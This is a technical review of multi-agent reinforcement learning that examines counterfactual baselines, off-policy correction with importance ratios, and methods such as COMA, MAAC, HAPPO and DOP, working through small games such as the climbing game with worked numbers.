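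When rewards are positive, the raw reward pulls the policy towards whatever actions the buffer contains, and a positive baseline pushes it away from them. Sheng and colleagues show that this push can be destructive. They studied a single language model that earns 1 or 0 for each answer, with its probability of success as the baseline. They write the update on replayed data as a pull towards the successful responses plus a push away from the policy that generated the data. The push is zero while the current policy is identical to that one, but it magnifies any small difference between them.

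To test this, the researchers reset the model to its starting point and repeated a 1,000-step training run on the stored responses, in their original order. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose at first, then fell to almost zero by step 100. With truncated importance ratios, the replayed model's accuracy kept pace with the original's until about step 600, then also dropped sharply. The baseline in this experiment is a state value rather than a counterfactual one, but it harms training through the same average score.

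### Correcting the actions

An importance ratio reweights a stored action by how likely it is now:

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_i(a_i\mid s)}{\beta_i(a_i\mid s)}.$$

In the table, the ratio is 0.4 when agent 1 plays 1 and 1.6 when it plays 0. Multiplying each sample by its ratio brings both buffer averages back to 0.48. The baseline cancels again, because $\beta_i\,\rho_i\,\nabla\log\pi_i=\nabla\pi_i$, which sums to zero over the agent's actions. The learner only needs to store the probability of each action along with the action.

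Agent $i$'s own ratio corrects only for the change in its own policy, so its partners' actions still follow their old policies. The joint ratio, the product of all the agents' ratios, corrects for every agent's change but has very high variance in a large team. If each of $n$ agents has moved from playing 1 with probability 0.5 to playing it with probability 0.2, the variance of the joint ratio is $1.36^n-1$, which is 0.36 for one agent, 21 for ten and 468 for twenty. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *DOP*, identify this exponential growth as a main obstacle to off-policy learning in teams.

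A learner with a critic can avoid ratios by keeping the stored states and replacing the stored actions. One way is to draw new actions for all the agents from their current policies and ask the critic for the value. Another is to sum over the agent's own actions:

$$\sum_{a_i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

COMA's critic already outputs every value in this sum. Any baseline contributes exactly zero to the sum, not just zero on average, so there is no noise from the agent's own choice of action for the AU to remove.

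To compare these remedies, suppose agent 2 has changed as well, from playing 1 half the time to 90% of the time. Agent 1's true gradient is now 0.61. With an exact critic, the remedies give:

| Use of the stored data | Mean gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| AU, no correction | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| AU, own ratio | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| AU, joint ratio | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| AU, both actions redrawn | 0.61 | 0.86 |
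| Sum over own actions, partner's action from the buffer | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Sum over own actions, partner's action redrawn | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Redrawing both actions has the highest variance of the unbiased methods because agent 1 now rarely plays action 1, but the learner can redraw any number of times without gathering new experience.

The methods that use agent 2's stored action give 0.48, which is the correct gradient for agent 2's old policy. The error does little harm here because action 1 is better whatever agent 2 does. But suppose the team earns 1 when the two actions match, and agent 2 has gone from playing action 1 a fifth of the time to four fifths. If agent 1 plays each action half the time, its gradient should be +0.15, but correcting the old data with only agent 1's ratio gives −0.15.

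No method in the table corrects the distribution of states, which doesn't matter in a game with only one state. In a longer task, the buffer contains the states that earlier policies reached. If a policy could set its probabilities separately in each state, the wrong mix of states would mainly affect how fast it learned in each one. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so training may lower its performance in states the team often visits now to improve it in states the team no longer visits. A full correction multiplies the ratios of every agent at every earlier step. For ten agents and twenty steps, with the same change in policy as before, that product has a variance above $10^{26}$, so most methods leave the state distribution uncorrected.

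Old data is less reliable when agents communicate, because a stored observation may include messages that the agent's partners would no longer send. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) corrects the messages in the stored data. It also tests a simpler remedy, which is to store the training iteration with each record and give that number to the critic to indicate the record's age.

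### Training the critic

A critic that takes the joint action as input needs no ratio for the action in an old record because, as Lowe and colleagues pointed out, what follows a joint action does not depend on the policies that chose it. Only the next action has to come from the current policies:

$$y = r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a').$$

This is a one-step expected target. The sum covers $|A|^n$ joint actions, but a single joint action sampled from the current policies gives an unbiased, though noisier, estimate.

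One-step targets depend heavily on the critic's existing estimates. If the team wins a battle at step 50, that reward takes many rounds of updates to affect the values at step 1. COMA therefore uses returns over several steps. But the later steps of a stored return contain actions chosen by the old policies. To correct for this with importance ratios, the learner has to multiply the joint ratios of those steps, so the variance grows with both the number of agents and the number of steps.

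Tree backup avoids the ratios. At each later step it averages the critic's values over all the actions the team might now take, then replaces the value of the action in the record with what followed it. For two steps, the target is

$$y=r_0+\gamma\Big[\sum_{a'\neq a_1}\pi(a'\mid s_1)\,\hat Q(s_1,a')+\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\Big(r_1+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_2)\,\hat Q(s_2,a')\Big)\Big].$$

The general form that Wang and colleagues use adds up corrections over $k$ steps:

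$$y=\hat Q(s_0,a_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{t}\lambda\,\pi(a_l\mid s_l)\Big)\Big[r_t+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_{t+1})\hat Q(s_{t+1},a')-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The old policies' probabilities do not appear, so the learner need not have stored them, and no weight exceeds 1.

With five agents and ten actions each, the sum over joint actions needs 100,000 values from the critic at every later step. DOP makes this sum easy to compute by building the critic as a weighted sum over agents. A second problem is that the weights on later steps shrink quickly, because each step multiplies the weight by the probability of a whole joint action. If all five agents chose actions that now have probability 0.5 at each step, the weight is 1/32 after one step and about 1/1,000 after two. The target then contains little more than the first reward and the critic's own estimates, so most of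 the benefit of using several steps is lost.

### MAAC: a counterfactual baseline with a replay buffer

*Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2018) introduced MAAC, which trains stochastic policies from a replay buffer with a counterfactual baseline. MAAC is therefore an exception to the later claim in *DOP* (Wang et al., 2020) that existing multi-agent policy gradients with stochastic policies did not support off-policy learning. *DOP* groups MAAC with deterministic methods, but in MAAC's equations, every action is sampled from a probability distribution.

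MAAC allows agents to have different rewards, so its critic estimates a separate value $Q_i$ for each agent. With a shared reward, these all estimate the same joint action value. The critic uses attention to weight information from the other agents. It encodes each agent's observation and action as a vector, compares agent $i$'s encoding with the others', and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. A small network then takes the weighted sum of the others' encodings, along with agent $i$'s own encoding, and outputs the value. The critic uses four sets of weights at once, all produced by parameters that the agents share.

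To compute the baseline, Iqbal and Sha give the network one output for each of agent $i$'s actions, as in COMA, so they can compute the average under the current policy exactly. For continuous actions, they suggest estimating the average from samples or learning it with a separate output.

MAAC takes its learning rule from soft actor-critic, a single-agent method that rewards randomness in order to keep the agent exploring. With $o$ for the agents' observations, the critic's target is

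$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\big[\hat Q_i(o',a')-\alpha\log\pi_i(a_i'\mid o_i')\big],\qquad a'\sim\pi.$$

This is a one-step target whose next actions come from slowly updated copies of the policies. The extra term is larger for less likely actions, and $\alpha$, set to 0.01, controls its strength. The actor's gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\big(Q_i(o,a)-b_i(o,a_{-i})-\alpha\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\big)\Big],$$

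where $D$ is the buffer. The observations are old, but every agent's action is new. The baseline therefore cancels, and no ratio appears anywhere. Iqbal and Sha contrast this with the method of Lowe and colleagues, which takes the other agents' actions from the buffer, and warn that agents trained that way may fail to coordinate with their partners' current policies.

This makes the actor depend entirely on the critic. Earlier teams may never have tried a redrawn joint action in that situation, so the critic has to extrapolate its value, and the stored data can't be used to check the estimate. The randomness bonus also changes the objective slightly, since it depends on the agent's own action.

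The buffer lets the critic train on each time step about 40 times on average. It holds a million steps, and after every 100 new ones, the critic trains on four random batches of 1,024.

Iqbal and Sha ran each method six times on three tasks. In Cooperative Navigation, agents have to spread out over a set of landmarks, and the average rewards per episode were:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
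| MAAC | −1.74 ± 0.05 |
| MAAC with equal attention to all agents | −1.76 ± 0.05 |
| COMA with soft actor-critic | −1.89 ± 0.07 |
| Lowe and colleagues' critic with soft actor-critic | −2.09 ± 0.12 |

All four methods subtract a counterfactual baseline and learn off-policy, so the differences between them come from the critics. Choosing which agents to attend to made almost no difference here. It mattered in a task where four rovers that cannot see their surroundings each depend on messages from one of four towers, with new pairs in every episode. MAAC did well in that task, but the version that attends equally to all agents did poorly.

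In the third task, agents collect treasure and carry it to agents that act as banks. MAAC beat Lowe and colleagues' critic by 17% with four agents, 98% with eight and 208% with twelve. COMA did badly on this task and the rover task, with or without the buffer, which Iqbal and Sha attribute to its use of a single critic for agents with different roles. These experiments show that a team can learn off-policy with a counterfactual baseline, but not how much the baseline contributed, because every version of MAAC uses it.

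### Data that are only slightly old

If the policies change slowly, recent episodes may need no correction. In the two-agent game, if agent 1's probability of playing 1 has fallen from 0.25 to 0.2, uncorrected replay with the AU gives a gradient of 0.57 instead of 0.48. That error may be worth accepting in exchange for more data.

Vasilev and colleagues took this approach with COMA. Their buffer holds the last 8 or 32 episodes. The learner trains on all of them, discards the oldest, plays one new episode and repeats, so it uses each episode 8 or 32 times without ratios. They also propose a strict version that discards episodes once the policy has moved too far from the one that produced them, but they did not test it. The acceptable change depends on the task. Training stayed stable on one StarCraft map despite a very large measured change in policy, apparently because many actions there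 have similar effects.

They also fixed a problem with COMA's critic. The original critic takes the observation and identity of the agent it is evaluating as input, so it can give two agents different values for the same joint action. One agent's update may then encourage a joint action while another's discourages it. Their critic always receives the same inputs for the same joint action. They updated it on the whole batch at once, whereas COMA updates its critic one time step at a time.

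Together, these changes more than tripled COMA's average win rate over 14 SMAC maps, with four runs per map. Data reuse and whole-batch updates each helped much less without the other, while the consistent critic added little. A simpler method with a state-value critic and no counterfactual baseline did better still when it reused data in the same way.

Data also come from older policies when many machines play episodes in parallel, because their copies of the policies lag behind the learner's. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zawalski, Osiński and colleagues, presents MA-Trace, which corrects for this lag with joint ratios, usually clipped to at most 1. The clipped ratios appear in both the critic's targets and the actor's gradient. The critic estimates state values, so MA-Trace has no counterfactual baseline.

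Clipping limits the variance but changes what the critic learns. The critic estimates the value of a policy between the current and the old one, with probabilities proportional to $\min(\beta(a\mid s),\pi(a\mid s))$. If an agent used to play action 1 half the time and now plays it a fifth of the time, that intermediate policy plays it about 29% of the time.

The actor's gradient is also biased, and a good baseline helps reduce this bias. In the first replay example, clipping agent 1's own ratio at 1 gives a gradient of 0.72 with the raw reward and 0.44 with the AU, compared with a true value of 0.48. The AU gives a smaller error because it is small for the action whose ratio the clipping changes.

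With 30 machines gathering data, training was unstable and ended with poor results when the ratios were left out. MA-Trace, which uses them, won 99% of battles on a map with 27 agents, although *Divergence-Regularized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Su and Lu, 2022) calls this type of correction intractable for teams. It probably worked because the data came from only slightly older policies. If 27 agents each move from a probability of 0.5 to 0.48, the variance of their unclipped joint ratio is only 0.04.

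### Old data within a single update

Even fresh episodes become partly off-policy if the agents update one after another. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) still recommends updating in turn, because simultaneous updates can make the team perform worse even when each update would help on its own.

In one example, two agents each pick a random number, and the reward is the product. The first agent's numbers average −0.25 and the second's average 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.06. The first agent can increase the expected reward by raising its average, because the second's is positive, while the second can increase it by lowering its average, because the first's is negative. If both move at once by 1, the largest step allowed, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to −0.56. If the first agent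 moves before the second, its average is already positive when the second updates, so the second also raises its average and the expected reward is 0.94.

Their method, HAPPO, updates the agents in a random order and reuses one batch of data for all of them. When agent $i$'s turn comes, it multiplies the joint advantage $\hat A(s,a)$ by the ratios of the agents that have already changed:

$$M_i(s,a)=\hat A(s,a)\prod_{j\ \text{before}\ i}\frac{\pi_j^{\text{new}}(a_j\mid s)}{\pi_j^{\text{old}}(a_j\mid s)}.$$

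The agent then maximises $M_i$ times its own ratio, which HAPPO clips as ordinary PPO does. Because $M_i$ includes the earlier agents' ratios, a record counts for more if those agents have become more likely to take the actions recorded in it. As in MA-Trace, the advantage uses a state value rather than a counterfactual baseline. The agents cannot update in parallel, a drawback that *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) points out.

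HAPPO clips the agent's own ratio but not the product. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) shows that the product can become very large. All the agents share one advantage, so they tend to change in the same direction and their ratios grow together. In a game that rewards the team when at least half its members play 1, the expected product under the new policies is at least $1.5^{m-1}/2$ for the $m$-th agent to update. For the last of 18 agents, this bound is more than 490. On a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, the variance of the weighted advantage reached about a million.

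Le and Ta clip the product so that it cannot exceed 1. This bounds the variance regardless of the number of agents, but it biases the estimate. The clipped version outperformed HAPPO on most of their tasks, most clearly when each update had less data. Clipping made little difference with three or fewer agents. *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021) had already clipped both the agent's own ratio and the product of its partners' ratios to limit variance.

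### Recent methods that keep the baseline

Another way to limit the damage from old data is to keep the policies from changing too fast. Su and Lu subtract a penalty from the reward when an agent's policy departs from its previous version, and derive an off-policy update from this objective. They combine this update with COMA, MAAC and three other methods, and report better results on most tasks.

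*Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2026) replaces the agent's action with one drawn at random from its own replay buffer and subtracts the critic's value for the resulting joint action as a baseline. This is a wonderful life utility (WLU) whose default follows the agent's past behaviour, close to what Wolpert and Tumer recommended. Huang avoids averaging over actions sampled from the policy, arguing that the critic may estimate their values poorly and so bias the gradient. However, errors in a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own action add noise to the gradient without biasing it.

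A second problem is that Huang's agents have deterministic policies, trained by following the gradient of the critic with respect to the agent's own action. Subtracting a baseline that does not contain this action leaves the gradient unchanged, so under this rule the baseline should have no effect. Huang reports better results than COMA, QMIX and others on driving tasks with two to seven controlled cars, and credits the baseline, but the paper's theory does not explain how it could have helped.

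Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, learn the counterfactual average directly, without first learning the joint action value. Their critic $\bar Q_i(s,a_{-i})$ takes the state and the other agents' actions as input. It gives an error for each step,

$$\delta_t^i=r_t+\gamma\,\bar Q_i(s_{t+1},a_{-i,t+1})-\bar Q_i(s_t,a_{-i,t}),$$

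and the advantage is a weighted sum of these errors over the following steps. If later errors are discounted only by $\gamma$, every intermediate estimate cancels and what remains is the observed return minus $\bar Q_i(s_t,a_{-i,t})$. On average this is the AU, with the return in place of a learned joint action value.

When training on stored data, Kim and colleagues multiply the later errors by importance ratios. They truncate these ratios twice so that the weights reflect the agent's own policy changes but its partners' policy changes don't dominate them.

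Kim and colleagues tested how well several advantage estimates identify a mistake. In a StarCraft-like battle with three agents, one agent stopped at random 5% of the time, and they measured how much lower its advantage was than its partners'. Their off-policy estimate produced the largest gap. COMA produced a smaller one, and the usual PPO estimate produced none because it gives every agent the same advantage. All the methods used the same PPO-style update, but COMA won the fewest battles. They attribute this to COMA's reliance on one-step estimates, which are prone to large errors, while the other methods used rewards from several steps.

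## DOP: a critic built as a sum over agents

At every later step, tree backup needs the team's average value under the current policies, which for an ordinary centralised critic has one term for every joint action. Wang and colleagues got round this in DOP (decomposed off-policy policy gradients) by restricting the critic to a weighted sum of per-agent action values:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\sum_i k_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a_i)+b(s).$$

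The weights $k_i$ cannot be negative, and neither they nor the offset $b$ depend on any agent's action. No agent has its own reward, so training adjusts all the parts together to reduce the difference between the whole sum and what the team received.

Value-based methods had used such decompositions for years. VDN adds up the agents' values, and QMIX combines them with a network whose output never falls when one agent's value rises. Wang and colleagues present DOP as bringing the idea to actor-critic methods, but Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, credit an earlier project by Bescuca. That project gave COMA a QMIX-style critic and improved its StarCraft results only slightly.

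Making the critic additive severely restricts what it can represent. One of an agent's actions can be worth 3 more than another, but that difference can't depend on whether a partner cooperates.

### The aristocrat utility under an additive critic

To see what the restriction buys, put the additive critic into the aristocrat utility (AU):

$$
\begin{aligned}
A_i(s,a)&=\hat Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid s)\Big[k_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a_i')+\sum_{j\neq i}k_j(s)\,Q_j(s,a_j)+b(s)\Big]\\
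&=k_i(s)\Big[Q_i(s,a_i)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid s)\,Q_i(s,a_i')\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The partners' terms and the offset stay the same when agent $i$ redraws its action, so the subtraction removes them. What remains is $k_i$ times agent $i$'s own advantage, which is the same whatever the partners did. (Early in the paper, the formula for COMA's baseline omits $\pi_i$, which turns the average into a plain sum. The appendix, where Wang and colleagues derive this result, has the correct version.)

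The two-agent game has no exact additive form, because agent 1's better action adds 4 when its partner plays 1 and only 2 when its partner plays 0. If both agents play at random, the additive critic with the smallest squared error gives these values:

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Team reward | Additive critic | Exact AU of agent 1 | AU from the additive critic | Gradient sample, exact AU | Gradient sample, additive critic |
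|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 10 | 9.5 | +2 | +1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 4 | 4.5 | +1 | +1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 6 | 6.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Every value in the third column is wrong by 0.5, but every gradient sample equals the true gradient. The critic replaces agent 1's effect in each case with its average effect, and the expected gradient depends only on that average. The exact AU leaves a variance of 0.06 because agent 1's effect depends on its partner. The additive critic cannot represent that dependence, so it eliminates this variance.

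Wang and colleagues simplify the gradient further. The agent's own average contributes nothing in expectation, so they drop it:

$$g_i=\mathbb{E}\big[k_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\big].$$

The mean is unchanged, but the noise may not be. The data fix $k_iQ_i$ only up to a constant, since $b$ can absorb the difference. If the critic happens to hold 7 and 4 for agent 1's two actions, the samples from this formula are 3.5 and −2, with a variance of 7.56. Subtracting the average of 5.5 brings both back to 0.75. (At uneven odds, the agent's own choice adds some noise even with the average in place, as it does for any AU.)

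### The training algorithm

The same cancellation makes tree backup affordable. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

$$\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a)=\sum_i k_i(s)\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,Q_i(s,a_i)+b(s).$$

With the decomposed critic, the sum has $n|A|$ terms instead of $|A|^n$. For the StarCraft map MMM, that means 200 terms, whereas Wang and colleagues put the full sum at $20^{10}$, about ten trillion.

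DOP stores each new episode in two buffers, one holding the latest 5,000 episodes and the other only the latest 32. The learner draws 16 episodes from the small buffer and updates the policies with the gradient above. For the critic it also draws 32 episodes from the large buffer and minimises a mixture of two squared errors:

$$\mathcal L=\kappa\,\mathcal L_{\text{tree backup}}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal L_{\text{on-policy}},\qquad \kappa=0.5.$$

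The large buffer supplies five-step tree-backup targets, and the small one supplies the TD($\lambda$) targets that COMA uses. As in COMA, the value estimates in the targets come from older copies of the networks.

So only the critic learns from the large buffer. The appendix also derives an off-policy gradient for the actors, but the algorithm doesn't use it. That gradient multiplies by the joint importance ratio, whose variance DOP was designed to avoid. The small buffer isn't strictly on-policy either, because it spans several updates.

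Wang and colleagues mix in recent data because tree backup gives so little weight to later steps. Another reason, which they do not mention, is that an additive critic cannot represent every joint value, so its best fit depends on how often each joint action occurs in the data.

In the matching game from the previous section, once agent 2 has gone from mostly playing 0 to mostly playing 1, agent 1's true gradient is +0.15. An additive critic fitted to the old data gives −0.15 instead, and one fitted to equal parts of old and new data gives zero. An unrestricted critic would learn the four rewards correctly from either dataset.

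### What the guarantees assume

Wang and colleagues argue that an additive critic's wrong values don't stop the policies from improving. Their analysis assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and a critic that minimises the squared error against the true joint values $Q$, with each joint action weighted by its probability under the current policies. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each entry $Q_i(s,a_i)$ is zero, which gives

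$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\big[Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,a)\big]=0$$

for every action that agent $i$ sometimes takes. The errors therefore cancel when averaged over the partners' actions. Averaged in the same way, the additive critic is just $k_iQ_i(s,a_i)$ plus a constant, so $k_iQ_i(s,a_i)$ must equal agent $i$'s marginal action value up to a constant.

$Q_i$ therefore ranks agent $i$'s actions in the same order as their marginal action values, provided $k_i$ is positive (the network enforces only that it isn't negative). Wang and colleagues claim only this order preservation, but for an additive critic the condition also makes the gaps between actions correct and the expected gradient exact. They state their lemma for any critic that increases with each $Q_i$, but the proof cancels a factor as if it were constant across the partners' actions, which is true only when the critic is linear.

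The step from ranking to improvement considers a small change in every policy, from $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ to $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)+\delta\,c_i(a_i)$. To first order, the team's expected value changes by

$$\delta\sum_i\sum_{a_i}c_i(a_i)\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big].$$

Each agent's changes sum to zero because its probabilities must add up to 1. If better actions receive larger changes, the sum of the changes weighted by the actions' values can't be negative. Applying the same argument at every later step shows that the expected return does not fall. The argument leaves out terms of order $\delta^2$, which include the effects of several agents changing at once. These effects made simultaneous updates go wrong in Kuba and colleagues' example with two random numbers.

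Even a tabular softmax policy can violate the condition on the changes. Suppose an agent's actions are worth 10, 9 and 0, and it plays them with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. A small gradient step makes the best action slightly less likely, because the parameter for the second-best action rises faster. The agent's expected value still goes up, since the step follows the true gradient, so the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary.

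DOP satisfies none of these assumptions exactly. It uses neural networks, trains them on targets that contain the critic's own estimates, and computes half of its loss on old data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first two gaps and expect the policy to still improve if the ranking is right in most cases. Their StarCraft critic also takes the true state as input instead of the agents' histories, so Amato's objection to COMA's critic also applies to DOP.

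For continuous actions, DOP switches to deterministic policies. Agent $i$'s network outputs an action $\mu_i(s)$, and the learner moves that action in the direction that raises $Q_i$:

$$g_i=\mathbb{E}\big[k_i(s)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(s)\,\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(s,a_i)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(s)}\big].$$

An additive critic suits this setting better. A smooth value function is nearly linear close to the team's current joint action, and a linear function is a sum over agents. Within a distance $\delta$ of that joint action, the error in the critic's values is at most of order $L\delta^2$, and the error in its gradient is of order $L\delta$, where $L$ bounds how quickly the value function's gradient can change. The replay buffer also contains actions much further away, and fitting the critic to those can make it less accurate near the current joint action.

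### The experiments

Wang and colleagues averaged every result over 12 runs. They began with a one-step game in which three agents each have 14 actions. The team receives 10 if the agents play actions 1, 5 and 9 respectively, and −10 for any of the other 2,743 joint actions. Over 10,000 steps, DOP's value estimates were worse than those of COMA and MADDPG (the method of Lowe and colleagues), but its gradients were far less noisy and it learned a better policy.

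The game's payoffs partly explain this. When its partners play at random, an agent's correct action is worth −9.90 on average and every other action −10. COMA's exact AU is zero unless both partners choose correctly, which happens with probability 1/196. Once an additive critic has learned the small average difference, it gives that difference in every sample.

Wang and colleagues compared DOP with COMA, VDN and QMIX on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) and reported that DOP beat all three by a wide margin. They believed it was the first multi-agent policy gradient method to significantly outperform the leading value-based methods on a benchmark with discrete actions. The abstract of the 2021 conference version drops the word "significantly".

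They then changed one part of DOP at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Critic trained only on recent data ($\kappa=0$) | Much worse than full DOP |
| Critic trained only on the large buffer ($\kappa=1$) | Much better than $\kappa=0$, but usually needs more episodes than the mixture |
| Recent data only, compared with COMA | Better and more stable than COMA |
| Tree backup that averages 200 sampled joint actions | Worsens as teams grow, eventually below the version with $\kappa=0$ |

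The first two rows are good evidence that old data help and that recent data add something. The last row is a little surprising, because averaging 200 samples already reduces the standard deviation of the sampling noise by a factor of 14.

The paper's argument depends most on the third row. Wang and colleagues say that this version differs from COMA only in its critic. They reason that since COMA's critic can represent more functions, COMA must be losing because its gradients depend on the partners' actions. On the map so_many_baneling, COMA's policies deteriorated after two million steps while the decomposed version remained stable. But a critic that can represent more functions is also harder to train, and COMA's has to estimate the values of joint actions that rarely occur in training. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether COMA lost because its gradients were noisy or because its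 critic was badly fitted.

The continuous-action experiments used simple simulated worlds. In one, five agents receive 10 if they all reach a landmark and −10 if they haven't done so within 25 steps. MADDPG and MAAC found successful arrangements but quickly lost them, while DOP converged. In another, ten agents must push a millstone clockwise until it is up to speed. DOP learned much higher values for clockwise pushes and again did best. This task suits an additive critic because the agents' pushes add together.

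### Centralised-decentralised mismatch

Wang and colleagues attribute many of these gains to fixing what they call centralised-decentralised mismatch. Each agent chooses its action alone, but a centralised critic scores that action together with everyone else's. If the partners explore or play badly, a good action receives a poor score and the agent plays it less. The agent's worse play then lowers its partners' scores.

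The partners can do this kind of harm in two ways. First, they can add noise, since the score of an action may vary with what they happened to do, and the agent then needs many samples to see its own effect. Second, an action that belongs to the best joint action may still be worse on average given how the partners currently behave, and more samples won't change that.

The paper blurs this distinction when it says that an agent will play its part of the best joint action less often if that action's marginal value is negative. This can happen in single gradient samples without a baseline, but the expected gradient depends on how the action compares with the agent's alternatives. In the game with 14 actions, the correct action's value of −9.90 is negative but still better than −10, so the expected gradient favours it. *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement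 Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) correctly states that the problem arises when an agent's part of the best joint action has a lower marginal action value than some other action.

DOP removes the noise from the partners. In the appendix, Wang and colleagues estimate that its gradient has only about $1/n$ the variance of one that uses the raw joint action value with no baseline. This assumes that the agents' contributions are independent and identically distributed, which they call a strong assumption. But when contributions simply add up, as with the hundred coin-tossing partners, COMA's exact AU already cancels all of the partners' noise. In theory, DOP's extra gain over the exact AU comes from its additive critic, which averages away the interactions between agents that the exact AU keeps.

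DOP still follows the marginal action value, though. Neither the 14-action game nor the landmark task tests whether this value is a good guide, because in both tasks an agent that does its part is never worse off on average than one that doesn't.

### The climbing game

The Climb Game, which Lyu and colleagues used, was a harder test that had existed for more than twenty years. It comes from Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). One agent picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

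| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The best outcome is 11, but if the column agent plays at random, row 1 has the worst average and row 3 the best. The column averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so the column agent also does best with its third action. At equal probabilities, the expected gradients for the row agent's three softmax parameters are −0.96, −0.74 and +1.70. Both agents therefore move away from the best joint action from the first update.

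DOP's critic fits this game badly. When both agents play at random, its least-squares value is −9.2 for the best joint action and 8.8 for row 3 with column 3. But it still produces the true gradient. COMA with an exact critic would move in the same direction on average, but with more noise.

From the cell worth 5, the row agent can gain by switching to row 2, and the column agent can then gain by switching to column 2, so the team may climb to 7. From there, neither agent can improve the payoff by switching alone. Row 1 becomes the row agent's best choice only when the column agent plays column 1 more than 61% of the time, assuming it splits the rest equally between the other columns. The column agent has no reason to play column 1 that often until the row agent plays row 1.

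Claus and Boutilier also compared agents that learned only the values of their own actions with agents that learned the value of every joint action. The second kind did only slightly better, because they still chose actions by averaging over what they expected their partner to do. An ordinary policy gradient that uses a centralised critic has the same weakness. In a related game that penalised failures to coordinate, the agents became less likely to reach one of the best outcomes as the penalty grew.

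In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) call this relative overgeneralisation, where agents prefer a worse equilibrium because their actions in it do better against arbitrary partners. They propose judging each action first by the highest reward it has earned, then gradually shifting to the average. In the climbing game, the highest rewards for rows 1, 2 and 3 are 11, 7 and 5, so the row agent would prefer row 1 early in training. Relying on the highest reward for too long is risky when rewards are random, because a mediocre action may have earned a high reward by chance.

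### Polarisation

The polarisation policy gradient of Chen and colleagues changes the values before the agents average them. Let $\bar a$ be the joint action in which each agent plays its currently most likely action. Up to a constant factor, their method replaces the joint action value with

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\exp\!\big(\eta\,[\hat Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,\bar a)]\big),\qquad \eta>0.$$

The exponential magnifies the differences between good joint actions and pushes the values of all the bad ones towards zero. In the climbing game with $\eta=1$, a payoff of −30 contributes almost nothing. If we leave out the common factor from $\bar a$, the row averages become about 19,958, 500 and 50, so row 1 goes from worst to best.

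Chen and colleagues prove that agent $i$'s part of the best joint action $a^*$ has the highest polarised average whenever

$$\eta>\frac{\ln\big(1/\pi_{-i}(a^*_{-i}\mid s)\big)}{Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a^{\text{second}})},$$

where $a^{\text{second}}$ is the second-best joint action. For the climbing game with random play, any $\eta$ above 0.27 is enough. The requirement grows as the partners become less likely to play their parts, and with nine partners choosing at random among three actions, the same gap of 4 would need an $\eta$ of about 2.5. The learner must also sample the best joint action to benefit, and ten such agents would do so about once in 59,000 tries. Nearly all of the expected gradient then comes from samples that the team hardly ever sees.

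The exponential changes what the agents maximise, so it isn't a baseline. Chen and colleagues also prove that the policies converge to the best joint action, but the proof assumes that this action is unique, that the joint values stay fixed, and that each agent learns while its partners keep their initial policies. In practice, all the agents learn at once, and the joint values change as they learn.

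The proof also assumes that every agent sees the state. In Dec-Tiger, where a tiger is behind one of two doors, opening the safe door has the highest joint value at the start, but the agents can't yet tell which door is safe. With a large $\eta$, a critic that takes the tiger's location as input would encourage them to guess a door instead of listening.

The exponential also magnifies errors in the critic, so the method trains two critics, uses the lower estimate for the action under evaluation and the higher one for $\bar a$, and caps the result.

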